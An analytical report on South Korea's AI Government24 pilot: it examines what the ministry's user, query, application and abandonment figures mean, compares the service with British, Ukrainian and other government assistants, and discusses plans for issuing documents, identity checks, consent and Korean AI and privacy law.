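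A Brazilian government chatbot had a similar average. According to the OECD, it reached 6 million students in a project to explain university admissions and exchanged an average of five messages per user. The government sent the first message, and only 3.5% of the students interacted with the chatbot, or about 210,000 people if that is a share of the 6 million. A press release could honestly report either the number reached or the number who interacted, although the first is nearly thirty times the second.

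Ukraine also provides the best evidence that a government AI service can attract many people quickly. In May 2026 it added a separate AI agent to the Diia phone app to produce residence records and pay traffic fines. EconoTimes reports that 3 million citizens used it in the first month. Adding an assistant to an app people already have can evidently attract millions, so a large number of individual users on Government24 would not be surprising. But if the 28.48 million were all different people, Government24 would have gained an average of 9.5 million new users a month for three months. That is about three times the Ukrainian agent's first month, and South Korea's population is less than three times Ukraine's.

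### How many Koreans use generative AI at all

The figure of 28.48 million also exceeds the government's estimate of how many Koreans use any generative AI. In July 2026 Nam (2026), in the Korea Times article *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, gave that estimate as around 23 million people, or 44.5% of the population. TechRadar's *‘Other governments will be watching this closely’* attributes the estimate to the Ministry of Science and ICT and describes it as the number who have used generative AI at some point. If the 28.48 million were all different people, AI Government24 alone would have had over 5 million more users than all generative AI services in the country combined.

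The science ministry's estimate is too shaky to rule out that the 28.48 million users are distinct people. TechRadar also reports that ChatGPT alone had an estimated 23.45 million monthly users in South Korea, slightly more than the ministry's estimated total for all services. Either the ministry's estimate is low or out of date, or the ChatGPT figure counts some people more than once.

Other estimates of how many Koreans use generative AI vary widely. 조 (2026), in *MS “韓 생성형 AI 사용률 40% 첫 돌파…세계 12위로 상승”*, reports that Microsoft's AI Economy Institute put the share at 40.6% in June 2026, up 3.5 percentage points in a quarter. That is about 21 million people if the share applies to the whole population, and fewer if it applies only to people of working age. 홍 (2026), in *국민 10명 중 8명 AI 쓴다...유료 결제는 4명 중 1명꼴*, describes a survey of 2,000 people aged 15 to 69 by the company Incross, in which eight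 in ten used generative AI. That would be around 30 million people, slightly more than the 28.48 million.

Another problem with using any of these numbers as a ceiling is that the assistant's answers appeared together with the ordinary search results. People who used the assistant without noticing would say in a survey that they had not used it, but the ministry would still count them.

The comparison makes it less likely that the figure counts distinct people, but doesn't rule it out. The same is true of the assistant's place on the site. If ordinary searches were included in the count, the assistant could have reached a large part of the portal's audience without anyone choosing to try it. It would also have reached the same people again each time they needed another document.

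### Other counts of people in South Korea

The ministry has published a count of people before. In 2022 it announced that its National Secretary notification service, nicknamed Guppi, had passed 15 million subscribers. The service sent reminders for health checks, driving licence renewals and other such matters. Lim reports in *National Secretary 'Guppi' Surpasses 15 Million Subscribers* that the ministry presented this as more than one in four citizens. The conversion was reasonable because each subscription belongs to a particular person.

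Neither 한 nor 최, reporting on the June briefing, describes the 28.48 million users as "more than half of all citizens." That would have been a stronger headline than anything Hwang announced, and press offices rarely overlook such lines. Its absence from both reports suggests that the ministry did not make the comparison, though it may have done so elsewhere.

Guppi also needed at least nine months to reach 15 million users, helped by pandemic vaccine appointments. If the 28.48 million users were separate people, AI Government24 would have reached nearly twice as many in about a third of the time. The Benefit Notifier (혜택알리미) had a little over 4.15 million users by late September 2026, according to Seoul Shinmun (서울신문). People don't have to sign up to use a search box, so its audience should be larger than that of a notification service. These comparisons are therefore weaker evidence than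 the ratio of queries to users.

### How far apart the readings are

The evidence favours repeated visits, mainly because of the ratio of 1.07. In that case, the number of people depends on how often the ministry counted the average person. If it counted each person *k* times on average, then

people = 28.48 million ÷ *k*

and the number of queries per person is 1.07 × *k*.

| Times counted, on average | People | Share of population | Queries per person |
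|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5 million | 55% | 1.07 |
| 2 | 14.2 million | 27% | 2.1 |
| 4 | 7.1 million | 14% | 4.3 |
| 8 | 3.6 million | 7% | 8.6 |

If each person used the portal four times on average, which is plausible for a service that people use to get paperwork, the figure represents about 7.1 million people, or one in seven Koreans. It would represent more than half of Koreans only if each person were counted once.

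The foreign figures allow a rough estimate of *k*. If Koreans sent as many queries per person as Ukrainians sent messages, the 30.46 million queries came from about 5.3 million people. Greek citizens averaged about two completed visits every three months, and at that rate 28.48 million visits would come from just under 15 million people. A figure between 5 and 15 million people therefore seems reasonable, but neither country is a close match, and the true number could lie outside that range.

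To settle what the figure counts, the ministry would need to publish a definition. It would have to state whether a user is an account, a browser, a visit or a person on a given day, whether someone who sees an AI result without asking for one counts, and on what date the count stopped. At the pilot's pace, the running count would have passed 52 million, more than the country's population, in the second half of August 2026. A total that large couldn't consist entirely of different residents, but it still wouldn't show how many people were counted.

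Hwang's claim that Koreans use AI Government24 more than any other government AI service could well be true even if only 7 million people, or fewer, used it, because the assistant is part of the country's most popular public-service portal. Its most obvious rival is the AI National Secretary in the Naver and KakaoTalk apps. Checking the claim would require figures for both services in the same unit, either people or visits, because one person can make many visits.

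## What people typed and whether the answers helped

한 reports that 93% of queries in the pilot were keywords and only 7% were natural-language queries, meaning sentences in everyday words. Out of 30.46 million queries, that makes about 28.3 million keyword searches and 2.1 million sentences. The ministry built the assistant for people who don't know the official name of the service they need, but most pilot users apparently did know it.

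The 93% is more likely to be a share of queries, as 한 writes, than a share of users, as 최 writes. The ministry can classify each query by reading it, but a user who types a name one day and a sentence another belongs in both groups.

The split is also only a rough guide to how many people needed help with official names. Someone who types just *isa*, the ordinary word for moving house, may never have heard of a *jeonip singo*, the official report of a move, while someone who types the full sentence "please give me my resident registration abstract" already knows the official name. 한's article doesn't explain how the ministry sorted such cases, so the share of people who lacked the official term could be higher or lower than 7%.

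### Differences by age

The youngest and oldest users wrote in sentences more often than other users. Natural-language queries made up 10.8% of queries from people in their teens or younger and 8.7% of queries from those aged 60 or over. According to 한, the ministry attributed this to people who are unfamiliar with administrative terms or prefer to explain their situation.

That is plausible, and it fits the 2024 survey, in which older people found it hardest to locate the right website and teenage non-users often didn't know where to look. But the differences between age groups are small. Even among teenagers, about 89% of queries were keywords. Among people aged 60 or over, the share of queries written as sentences was less than two percentage points above the average.

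The gap could also come from what people were looking for. A 17-year-old rarely needs the land register, and a 68-year-old is more likely than a 40-year-old to be looking for benefits, which are easier to describe than to name. To separate the two explanations, the ministry would have to compare people of different ages who wanted the same service.

Neither reporter explains how the ministry knew users' ages. The most likely source is the portal's login, since a Korean resident registration number begins with the holder's date of birth. Website analytics tools can also estimate a visitor's age from browsing habits, but not very reliably.

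If the ages came from logins, the figures leave out everyone who searched without logging in. Among older people, that group probably includes many who find websites difficult and would rather write a sentence. People also search for relatives, and a woman of 45 who logs in to find help for her father counts as 45. Both problems would make the 8.7% figure too low, but it is impossible to tell by how much.

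### Two conversations

In the ministry's best example, a 70-year-old living alone asked a question with *hyetaek* (혜택, "benefit") misspelt as *hyetak* (혜탁). According to 한, the assistant recommended the tailored care service and job support, then guided the user to the application.

The recommendations look sensible, but they are only a starting point. The message includes an age and a household but nothing about income or health, and eligibility for programmes like these often depends on both. 한 doesn't mention the basic pension, a monthly payment to lower-income people aged 65 or over, which a welfare officer would probably bring up first. But his list ends with "and others", so the assistant may have included it.

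The other example is a series of questions about support during pregnancy and help with the cost of infertility treatment. 한 doesn't quote them, but a hypothetical exchange can illustrate why the assistant's use of earlier turns mattered. A woman might ask about help with infertility treatment and then type "does it cover a second attempt?" A keyword search would treat this as a new search, with nothing for "it" to refer to, while an assistant that keeps the earlier question can connect "it" to the treatment.

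Few people asked the assistant follow-up questions. There were only slightly more queries than users, so if every counted user asked at least one question, at most 6.5% of queries can have been follow-ups. This is true whether the ministry counted people or visits.

Users of GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers questions using the British government's published guidance, asked more questions per conversation than the Korean users. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), a report by the agency that built it, describes a review of 419 conversations from its first pilot. They contained 1,084 questions and answers, or about 2.6 questions per conversation. The British users probably asked more because they had signed up to try a chatbot, whereas many of the Koreans had come for a certificate.

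The ministry chose both of its examples, presumably because they went well. They show that the assistant could handle a misspelt sentence and a follow-up question, but not how often it did so across 2.1 million sentences.

### Reaching an application

The ministry's main evidence that the answers helped is the application-stage rate. According to 한, 54.9% of the services the AI recommended led on to the application stage. The ministry took this as a sign that the assistant was connecting people to the administrative process as well as giving them information.

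It is unclear what the 54.9% is a share of. If 100 people each got an answer recommending three services, and 55 of them opened one application, the rate would be 55% of answers but only 18% of recommended services. 한's wording suggests a share of recommended services, but 54.9% would then be remarkably high, because few people want to apply for everything on a list. The ministry more likely counted answers, or only the service a user clicked on.

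Either way, the rate presumably excludes people who received no recommendation, including those whose questions the assistant refused because the match was weak. It may also exclude people who gave up waiting, who made up 18.7% of users, according to the ministry. If it does, and everyone who waited got a recommendation, about 45 of every 100 people who started a query reached an application (81.3% × 54.9%). Refusals would lower that number.

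A more serious problem is that the rate combines keyword queries with sentences. A man who types "land register" has already decided to get one, and he would probably have reached the application with the old search too. Let *k* be the application-stage rate for keyword queries and *s* the rate for sentences. If recommendations divided between the two in the same proportions as queries, then

0.93*k* + 0.07*s* = 54.9%

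If none of the sentences people typed led to an application, the application rate for all other queries (*k*) would be 59.0%. If all of them did, it would be 51.5%. Both rates are believable for people who know which document they want, so the overall figure can't show whether the assistant helped everyone who wrote a sentence or no one. The ministry could settle this by publishing the application rate for sentences (*s*).

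A user can also reach the wrong application. The resident registration abstract in the ministry's examples, the *deungbon* (등본), covers a household. A similar document, the *chobon* (초본), covers one person and can list their past addresses. Koreans confuse the two often enough that someone might well order a *deungbon* when their bank wants a *chobon*. That person would count towards the 54.9% and find out about the mistake at the bank.

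A user may reach the right benefit application but not qualify for the benefit. The 70-year-old could fill in the form for the tailored care service and be rejected weeks later. People also abandon forms halfway because they lack a document or can't get through the identity check. And many services on Government24 have only a description and a link to another provider, so "application stage" may sometimes mean only that the user clicked through to another website.

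But the remaining 45.1% were not all failures. Someone who asks about support for infertility treatment may read the answer, talk to her husband and apply the next month. A person who learns that they are too young for a benefit has received a useful answer and has no reason to go further.

A completion rate would be more informative, and the ministry should be able to calculate one for certificates that the portal issues itself. The ministry promised to delete the conversations, so it would have to link each recommendation to the finished request without keeping them, but an anonymous tally would be enough.

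### Six seconds

The abandonment rate, the share of users who left while waiting for the assistant's answer, was 18.7%. That would be about 5.3 million of the ministry's user total, though some people may have left more than once.

According to 한, the ministry noticed that many people with a definite purpose gave up if the answer took more than six seconds. His examples are land and property documents and the seal certificate (인감증명), which confirms that a personal seal is the one its owner has registered. People looking for benefits they might qualify for tended to tolerate longer waits. 한 does not suggest that the system itself cuts off answers after six seconds.

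The difference makes sense because the man who wants the land register knows its name, expects a search box to respond almost at once and has other ways to find it. The language model adds nothing he needs. The 70-year-old doesn't have a name to look up elsewhere, and a good answer could be worth money every month. People who have made the effort to type a whole sentence are probably also more willing to wait.

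Some of the people who left may have found what they wanted in the keyword results, which the portal showed beside the AI's by late June. Someone who clicked on the land register there after two seconds might count as having abandoned the AI's answer, even though the search had worked. If the ministry counted such clicks as abandonment, the 18.7% figure overstates the problem.

한 gives no average response time. But if most of the people who left did so after six seconds, at least about one answer in ten took longer than that. The real share is probably much higher, since other people waited without leaving.

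GOV.UK Chat took an average of 10.7 seconds to answer. The Government Digital Service found that its users accepted this wait, although their satisfaction rose when the Service simulated faster answers in a study of 144 people. GOV.UK Chat answers questions about guidance and doesn't issue certificates, so its users resemble the Koreans who were looking for benefits. Many of the Koreans who wanted a land register would have left if answers had taken that long.

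Streaming, which shows the first words of an answer while the model is still writing the rest, is a common way to make a wait feel shorter. British users liked it in tests, but it conflicts with the safety checks. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a guardrail that checks each answer after the model has written it, which is too late if the user is already reading the beginning. Any assistant that checks its answers this way has the same problem.

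The ministry plans to speed up answers for people who know what they want. For many of them, Government24 could do this by checking each query against its list of document names and using the language model only when nothing matched. This would work much like the old search box and give most people their results almost at once. GOV.UK Chat already sorts incoming messages into types, such as greetings, requests for advice and real questions, and handles each type differently.

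### A search box for most people

One can read these figures as a success. Over about three months, people typed 2.1 million sentences into a government website, about eighty times the number of questions in both GOV.UK Chat pilots together. A keyword search would have returned nothing useful for many of those sentences. An assistant for people who don't know the official terms can be worthwhile even if 93% of queries come from people who do.

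The assistant seems to have made some keyword users wait for help they didn't need, and there were about thirteen keyword queries for every query written as a sentence. The inconvenience was small if the keyword results appeared immediately beside the AI's answer throughout the pilot, but considerable if people had to wait for the AI first.

The reasons so few people wrote sentences are less clear. Habit probably explains much of it, since people have spent decades typing two or three words into search engines. Some users may not have realised that the box now accepted sentences. Others who didn't know a service's official name may never have reached Government24 because they searched Naver first, as many people in the 2024 survey did. The ministry may also have overestimated how often people don't know the name of a service.

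If people were following old habits or hadn't noticed the change, the ministry needs a clearer screen, and it plans to add example questions for older users. If the people who need help start on Naver, an assistant inside Naver will reach more of them than one on the government's portal. If few people have the problem, even a very good assistant will make little difference to the portal as a whole.

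Monthly figures would help to distinguish between them, because if habit was the main cause, the share of queries typed as sentences should have risen between March and June as people discovered what the box could do. 한 reports only a single figure for the whole period. Based on that figure, most people used AI Government24 as a search box, and the language model probably did little for them apart from correcting occasional spelling mistakes.

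### Accuracy, and the British comparison

한's account of the briefing doesn't show whether the assistant recommended the right services to people who wrote sentences. It contains no accuracy rate, satisfaction score or comparison with the old search. The ministry said it would make the answers more accurate, so it may have measured accuracy without publishing the result.

The other figures are hard to judge without a comparison. The 54.9% would be a large improvement if 40% of searches on Government24 led to an application in 2025, but a decline if 60% did. Even a 2025 figure would not isolate the assistant's effect, because the ministry introduced shorter forms and a guide to life events at the same time. A fairer test would show AI results to a random half of visitors and compare how many in each half completed a request.

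Other governments have published more about much smaller trials. In New Zealand, dns.govt.nz's *Lessons unlocked* reports that 85% of participants in a study found the government's assistant more efficient than their previous ways of finding information. This at least compares the assistant with the alternative, although it relies on people's impressions. Canada.ca (2025) reports accuracy rates of 94%, 95% and 96.7% for three successive trials of the AI Answers service. The trials covered 7,851 questions, and experts evaluated 30% of them, or roughly 2,400.

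Britain provides the most detailed comparison. The Government Digital Service ran two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat over 18 months. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions through a web version. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in four weeks through a version inside the GOV.UK phone app.

| Measure | AI Government24, from 한 | GOV.UK Chat, from the Government Digital Service |
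|---|---|---|
| Queries or questions | 30.46 million | about 26,500 |
| Accuracy | not given | 90% |
| Share of suitable questions answered | not given | 88% |
| Average response time | not given | 10.7 seconds |
| Users who found it useful | not given | 73% |
| Left while waiting | 18.7% | not given |
| Led to an application | 54.9% | not given |

The Korean government published figures on what users did afterwards, while the British government published figures mostly on the quality of the answers.

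Subject experts and automated tools together produced the British accuracy figure. The assessors rated an answer accurate only if it met all the standards for published government content, and many of the answers they marked inaccurate addressed only part of the question. The agency's earliest benchmark was 76%. In the app pilot, its staff reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions within the assistant's scope.

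The Government Digital Service checked whether each answer followed the retrieved guidance, addressed the question, got the facts right and included all the necessary details. It also checked whether the assistant performed consistently and avoided saying anything inappropriate. For routine testing, the agency compared answers with a set of known correct ones and had a language model grade them. These tests are practical to repeat after every change, but the human reviews matter because a grading model can have the same weaknesses as the model it grades.

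The answer rate of 88% covers only questions that government guidance could answer. This rate matters as much as accuracy, because an assistant can appear accurate by refusing difficult questions. Out of 100 suitable questions, GOV.UK Chat answered 88. If the 90% applies to those answers, about 79 were fully accurate, and the other 21 or so questions got an incomplete or wrong answer, or none at all. AI Government24 also refuses to answer when it is unsure, so an accuracy rate for it would mean little without the share of questions it refused.

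The British satisfaction figures are much weaker evidence. The agency reports that 73% of app users in a follow-up survey found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied. After rounding, those percentages match 33 and 29 of the 45 survey responses it lists for the app study. If the figures do come from those 45 people, the margin of error is about 13 or 14 percentage points either way.

Users' ratings of usefulness also seem to be a poor measure of accuracy. By the agency's own account, nearly 70% of users already found the prototype useful in 2023, so the share hardly changed while accuracy rose a great deal. The surveys covered different people, but the result isn't surprising, because people who have to ask a question can't easily spot a wrong answer. A high satisfaction score for AI Government24 would therefore not prove that it recommended the right services.

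The agency also tested its own product and had an interest in a good result. It says GOV.UK Chat is more accurate on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, but doesn't give their scores. Use has also been light since the pilots. According to Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), about 7,800 people asked 15,000 questions in the seven weeks after the assistant quietly appeared in the app on 26 March. Koreans typed more sentences than that into AI Government24 on an average day. The agency reports that GOV.UK Chat has performed as well in the app as it did in the recent pilot.

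The size of the Korean service is no obstacle to measuring its accuracy. The margin of error for a random sample of *n* answers, with a true accuracy of *p*, is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers were graded correct, the margin of error would be less than two percentage points, whether the sample came from 26,000 questions or 2.1 million. A few officials who know the benefits system could grade 1,000 answers in a couple of weeks. They should sample only queries written as sentences. A sample of all queries would consist mostly of document names, which are easy to match, so it would make the assistant look better than it is at the job the ministry built it for.

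### Outside tests

Nearly everything known about the assistant's performance comes from the ministry. 한 quotes only Hwang and the minister, and no university, newspaper or auditor seems to have published a systematic test. Digital Today criticizes South Korea's public digital services more generally, saying they rank among the best in the world but are less intuitive than private ones. That criticism concerns the websites the government hopes AI will improve, so it would be unfair to count it against the assistant.

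An outside researcher could test the assistant without much help from the ministry, since it is on a public website. The researcher could write 200 descriptions of everyday situations, ask experienced welfare officers to list the right services for each one, and compare the assistant's recommendations with the portal's keyword results. Some descriptions should contain spelling mistakes, and some should leave out a fact that decides whether a person qualifies, to test whether the assistant asks for it. A few should describe needs that no public service meets, where the correct response is to recommend nothing.

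## After the pilot: from guidance to issuing documents

At the June briefing the ministry also announced what would follow the pilot. According to 한, people will be able to get official documents from the end of 2026 by talking to the assistant and proving their identity, without filling in an online form. The ministry will start with high-demand documents, such as the resident registration abstract and the land register, and add others in stages.

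On the same day, 김 (2026) reported in the Newspim news article *AI가 정부 서비스 찾아준다…'AI 정부24' 12월 정식 개통* that AI Government24 would formally open in December, combining guidance and document issuing in one service.

### Where things stood on 5 December 2026

By 5 December the ministry had apparently not announced the service's opening. Minister Yoon had promised only that people would be able to complete a document request through conversation by the end of the year, so the service was not late. Because the ministry plans to add documents in stages, the service could open on time with just one or two.

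No usage figures newer than the June totals seem to have appeared either. Figures published after the opening should be easier to interpret, because the ministry can count issued documents without deciding what a "user" is.

News reports in early December gave 15 December as the date for AI for All, a government AI service that will help people obtain certificates. It is a separate programme from AI Government24, under the Ministry of Science and ICT.

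### Getting a resident registration abstract by conversation

The ministry has described the beginning and end of the new process but little in between. The closest working example is Kakao's version of the AI National Secretary. According to Lee, the AI first explains whether it can issue the document, then connects the user to the electronic certificate system after an identity check. A careful version on Government24 would probably go like this for the man whose bank wants an abstract:

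1. He types "I need a resident registration abstract for my bank", and the model matches this to the document.
2. The assistant settles what the abstract should include.
3. He proves his identity, for example with a certificate on his phone.
4. The assistant displays the request it is about to make, and he confirms it.
5. The issuing system takes the data from the register and delivers the document.

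The options and the confirmation are inferred. 한 mentions only the conversation, the identity check and the document.

The form that the ministry wants to remove is useful because it lets people choose whether an abstract includes past addresses, each person's relationship to the head of the household, and the full resident registration numbers of everyone at the address. A bank may insist on full numbers, but a sports club that wants proof of address should not see them. If the assistant always uses the same settings, some people will get a document their bank rejects, and others will disclose more than they need to. If it asks about every option in turn, it will repeat the form's questions in a slower conversation. The sensible compromise is for the assistant to ask what the document is for and suggest settings to match.

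During the pilot, the assistant could recommend a service without knowing who the user was. Issuing a document requires certainty about the user's identity, and a language model should not be used to establish it, because people can persuade a model to accept false claims. For example, a model might accept a man's claim that he has his ex-wife's permission to collect her abstract.

The usual protection is to have an ordinary program, rather than the model, decide whether to release a document. The model can pass on a request for "an abstract for the person who has just proved their identity", and the program checks that person's rights and fetches the document. If the model can't name anyone else in the request, a prompt attack can make it write nonsense but can't obtain a stranger's records. Like the present login, this doesn't stop a relative who has someone's phone and knows the PIN.

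**Consent.** Proving the man's identity doesn't establish what he wants. If he asks, "Do I need an abstract for a loan?", the assistant would go too far by issuing one. If he says, "Get me the papers for a loan", he is telling it to issue documents, but he may not know that one of them lists his wife and children.

A confirmation screen would prevent most wrong documents from being issued, and it adds only one tap. As an invented example, suppose people request a million documents a month and the assistant prepares the right one 98% of the time. Without confirmation, 20,000 of the documents issued would be wrong. If users noticed three quarters of these mistakes on the screen, the number would fall to 5,000. At the scale of Government24, even a small error rate affects many people.

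A mistaken register abstract is usually a nuisance, because the register hasn't changed and the applicant can request another. It is more serious if the system has already sent the document to the applicant's bank, because they can't take back their family's details.

Plots whose number begins with *san* (산, "mountain") appear in a separate forest register, so a user who requests the "land register" for such a plot is asking for the wrong document. The assistant should be able to catch this mistake from the plot number, and might do better than a user filling in a form.

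Requests that change a record carry far more risk. The woman who has moved house needs to file a move-in report, and if she rents, the legal protection of her deposit depends partly on that report. The protection starts the day after she has both moved in and filed, and she can lose it if the flat number is wrong. So it makes sense for the ministry to begin with certificates, although the man with the bank, who already knew what to ask for, will benefit first.

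In the pilot, the user completed the application and so was responsible for most errors in it. Once the system prepares the request, a wrong document could result from a vague instruction, a model error or outdated data. 한's account of the plan does not cover who would compensate someone for a loss.

If the ministry keeps the pilot's deletion rule, there will be little evidence in such disputes. The issuing system will presumably log which document it produced, but that log can't prove what the person asked for. A short receipt would solve the problem without the ministry storing the conversation. It could list the document, the options, the recipient and the time of confirmation, and the user could have a copy.

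### Ukraine's Diia agent

Ukraine already has a similar service, the AI agent in its Diia app. According to EconoTimes, the agent launched on 14 May 2026 with three functions: residence records for adults, residence records for children, and payment of traffic fines. The residence record closely resembles the Korean abstract, which makes the service a direct precedent.

The Ukrainian government also started with a short list. It probably separated children's records from adults' partly because a parent requesting a child's record acts for someone else, and the system has to check that relationship. A Korean abstract avoids part of this problem because it covers the whole household, but the ministry will face it when people want documents for a parent who lives elsewhere.

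Ukraine went further in one respect by letting its agent pay fines from the first day. A payment to the wrong account is harder to undo than an unwanted certificate, but the agent has little to interpret because the amount and recipient of a fine are already in a government database.

The agent's 3 million users in its first month are good evidence that a government can offer such a service at scale, but weaker evidence that it works well. The number comes from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, and EconoTimes does not report how many records the agent produced, how often it chose the wrong one or how many people gave up. Korean officials learning from Diia would need those figures more than the number of users.

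Ukraine added voice to its Diia assistant later. By October users could speak to it on the web portal, but the government was aiming to add voice to the mobile app by the end of 2026. 최, by contrast, says the Korean service will issue documents through spoken conversation alone. That is an ambitious target for a first release, and the ministry may well introduce typed requests first.

### Data, location and voice

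Besides the agent, 한 reports plans for standardised data across ministries, faster answers for people who know what they want, more personal recommendations, and better access for older users.

Standardised data matters more for an agent than for an assistant that only gives guidance. A person who reads that a benefit is for "residents aged 65 or over" can work out whether applicants must be 65 today or by the end of the year, but a program needs the rule in a fixed form, with "resident" and "age" meaning the same thing in every ministry's records. Otherwise, the agent would need separate instructions for each office, and an error in one set might go unnoticed for months.

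The ministry also wants to recommend benefits based on a user's location and interests. This is most useful for local benefits, which the 70-year-old living alone is unlikely to find by herself. But local benefits usually depend on the registered address, so the location of her phone is a poor guide to what she can claim. If she spends a week with her daughter in Busan, she is still a resident of her own district. Phone location is better suited to finding the nearest community centre.

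A feature still under review would let the AI analyse certificates a person has already obtained and give more specific answers. With an abstract, the 70-year-old wouldn't have to explain that she lives alone in a particular district. But the document also contains much of what the pilot's filter was designed to hide from the model. The ministry could extract the relevant facts, such as age, district and household size, and discard the rest before anything reaches the model.

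The ministry plans a dedicated screen, example questions and stronger voice functions for older people. Speech helps people who type slowly or can't read small print, and it may encourage them to describe their situation as they would to an official. But the names of official documents sound alike, other people in the room can hear the answer, and a recognisable voice is poor proof of identity now that software can imitate one.

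People who use voice still have to pass the identity check. An older man who has never set up a certificate on his phone will still get stuck there, though he will have fewer boxes to fill in first. If the ministry wants people like him to get documents on their own, the identity check may deserve as much attention as the conversation.

The Benefit Notifier is also changing. In late September 서울신문 reported that the government would expand guidance for events such as looking for work, having a child and moving house, along with automatic applications and a voice service for civil-affairs requests. Automatic applications could help people who have never heard of a benefit more than any search tool, because they wouldn't have to ask about it. They also make consent harder, since some people may not want an office to know that they are poor or unwell, even if they would receive money.

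### The strategy of 25 August

The "AI democratic government" strategy that the ministry took to the Cabinet on 25 August 2026 includes round-the-clock AI advice in five fields, according to 박:

- **Welfare:** care services.
- **Safety:** help in disasters and other emergencies.
- **Tax:** deductions, filing deadlines and reliefs.
- **Agriculture:** pests, growing techniques and farm policy.
- **Food and drugs:** information on diet, among other things.

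The system will also answer questions about the symptoms and prevention of infectious diseases. 강 reports in Seoul Shinmun that the five-field service will start in 2027.

These fields need different kinds of caution. A farmer given poor advice about a pest may lose part of a crop, and a taxpayer given the wrong deadline may owe a penalty, but a person with a fever who is falsely reassured could be in danger. An assistant built to find forms can refuse when it has no good match, but to advise on symptoms, it must also recognise when someone should see a doctor.

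Under the strategy, the government intends to link Government24, the National Secretary and the Benefit Notifier from 2027, and to offer personal guidance through a single window called the AI National Secretary. AI Government24 may therefore not keep its own name for long, but the unified service will still need all the work on data, matching and document issuing.

A separate disaster service, 국민안전24, will bring safety information together in 22 languages and warn people of risks near them. An AI work system that will help officials review laws and draft reports is to reach 47 central ministries by December.

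The government plans to introduce ethics standards for public-sector AI and a public AI impact assessment to deal with risks to privacy, security and ethics. Neither 박 nor 강 describes what the assessment will cover, who will carry it out or whether the public will see the results. If it applies only to new projects, AI Government24 could be exempt because it would already be open. The service would be an obvious candidate for early assessment because it is about to issue official documents to millions of people.

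### The rules that already apply

The ministry doesn't have to wait for the new standards, because two existing laws already apply to much of what it plans.

The AI Basic Act, South Korea's general law on AI, took effect on 22 January 2026, just under seven weeks before the pilot opened. Its main duties apply to organisations, including state bodies, that develop AI or offer services based on it. The ministry therefore very probably has to tell people in advance that AI Government24 uses generative AI, and to label what the model writes. The service's name may partly meet the first duty, but people can use the assistant without noticing the name, so a clear label beside the answer is safer. The certificate itself should not need a label, because its contents come from the register rather than the model.

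The Act adds stricter duties for "high-impact" AI. One category covers decisions by public bodies that affect citizens, such as checking whether someone qualifies for a public service. Operators of high-impact systems must manage risks, be able to explain results as far as technically feasible, protect users, keep records and provide for human oversight.

| What the system does | Is it likely to count as high-impact? |
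|---|---|
| Recommends a benefit | Probably not, because an official still decides |
| Issues an abstract to the person it concerns | Probably not, because it copies an existing record |
| Files a benefit application automatically | Unclear, and it depends on how much the system decides |
| Approves or rejects a benefit | Very likely |

These are interpretations of the Act's wording, and a regulator or court could disagree. The government has also said it will not impose fines under the Act for at least the first year.

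The Personal Information Protection Act affects the service's daily operation more. A public body may process personal data without consent when its legal duties require this, which should cover issuing an abstract to the person who requests it. The same reasoning would be hard to apply to recommendations based on that person's interests, so the ministry would be wise to ask for consent there. Health details, such as those in questions about infertility treatment, need separate consent or a specific legal basis.

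Resident registration numbers have even stronger protection. An organisation may process them only where the law specifically allows it, and the person's consent is not enough. A company that offers documents through its own chatbot therefore has good reason to let only the government's system handle the number.

The privacy law also requires public bodies to assess the effect on privacy before they start or substantially change very large systems of personal data. Government24 is easily large enough, and an agent that can request documents looks like a substantial change. If the ministry has hired a company to process personal data, it must supervise that company and disclose its name, so the portal's privacy policy would be a good place to look for the name. The ministry might argue that the filter masks personal data before it reaches the contractor, but that is true only if the filter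 catches all of it.

People can also refuse some fully automated decisions or demand an explanation of them. This right does not cover automatic administrative decisions under the General Act on Public Administration, which permits full automation only where a statute provides for it and the official has no discretion. Many benefit decisions involve discretion, so although an agent can lawfully prepare the application, an official will generally have to decide it.

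### A second government assistant

AI for All is the Ministry of Science and ICT's programme to give every resident free AI services built mainly on Korean models. Three groups of companies, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, are developing competing versions. On 2 December the ministry confirmed that the services would launch on 15 December and that each company was carrying out a final review, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026).

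The public AI service has a broader purpose than AI Government24. It will include general chatbots similar to ChatGPT, and the government wants to reduce the country's dependence on foreign ones. AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026) quotes President Lee as telling the Cabinet, "Our data should be managed by us, utilised by us."

AI for All deliberately overlaps with the Interior Ministry's work. *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too* (Kim and Han, 2026) describes a plan for it to work with the ministry's National Secretary service to issue certificates, including resident registration documents, inside the chatbot window. It would also book public facilities, recommend scholarships and help people apply for welfare benefits. *South Korea promises free homegrown AI chatbot this year* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that the government gave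 priority to public agents because foreign platforms lack them. ChatGPT, for example, can't produce a resident registration abstract, though a Korean chatbot may struggle to beat it at writing an essay.

| Service | Who runs it | Documents by conversation | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Government24 | The Interior Ministry | Planned, starting with abstracts and land registers | Formal opening due in December |
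| AI National Secretary pilot | Naver and Kakao, with the Interior Ministry | About 100 types of certificate | In use since March |
| AI for All | Groups led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao | Planned | Launch due on 15 December |
| Unified AI National Secretary | The Interior Ministry | Expected to combine existing services | Due in 2027 |

By the end of the year, the man with the bank might be able to ask for his abstract in six places, counting both versions of the AI National Secretary and all three versions of AI for All. He would get the same document from each, but they would differ in which company sees his conversation, how well the assistant understands him and whom he calls when something goes wrong.

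There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, because people already spend their time in messaging and search apps, and a government portal is unlikely to become as familiar. If one assistant is poor, they can use another. The drawback is that someone who types "I moved house" could get six different lists of things to do. Shared data on services would reduce that risk, so the Interior Ministry's work on standards matters well beyond its own portal.

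The companies' plans vary in their relevance to issuing documents. *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle* (Nam, 2026) reports that SK Telecom will concentrate on an agent that makes phone calls for users. Kakao's trademark application covers money management, tax help and payments. KT's covers software for finding and using public services, but at the end of November KT was still "exploring" ways for its agent to obtain government documents and submit applications.

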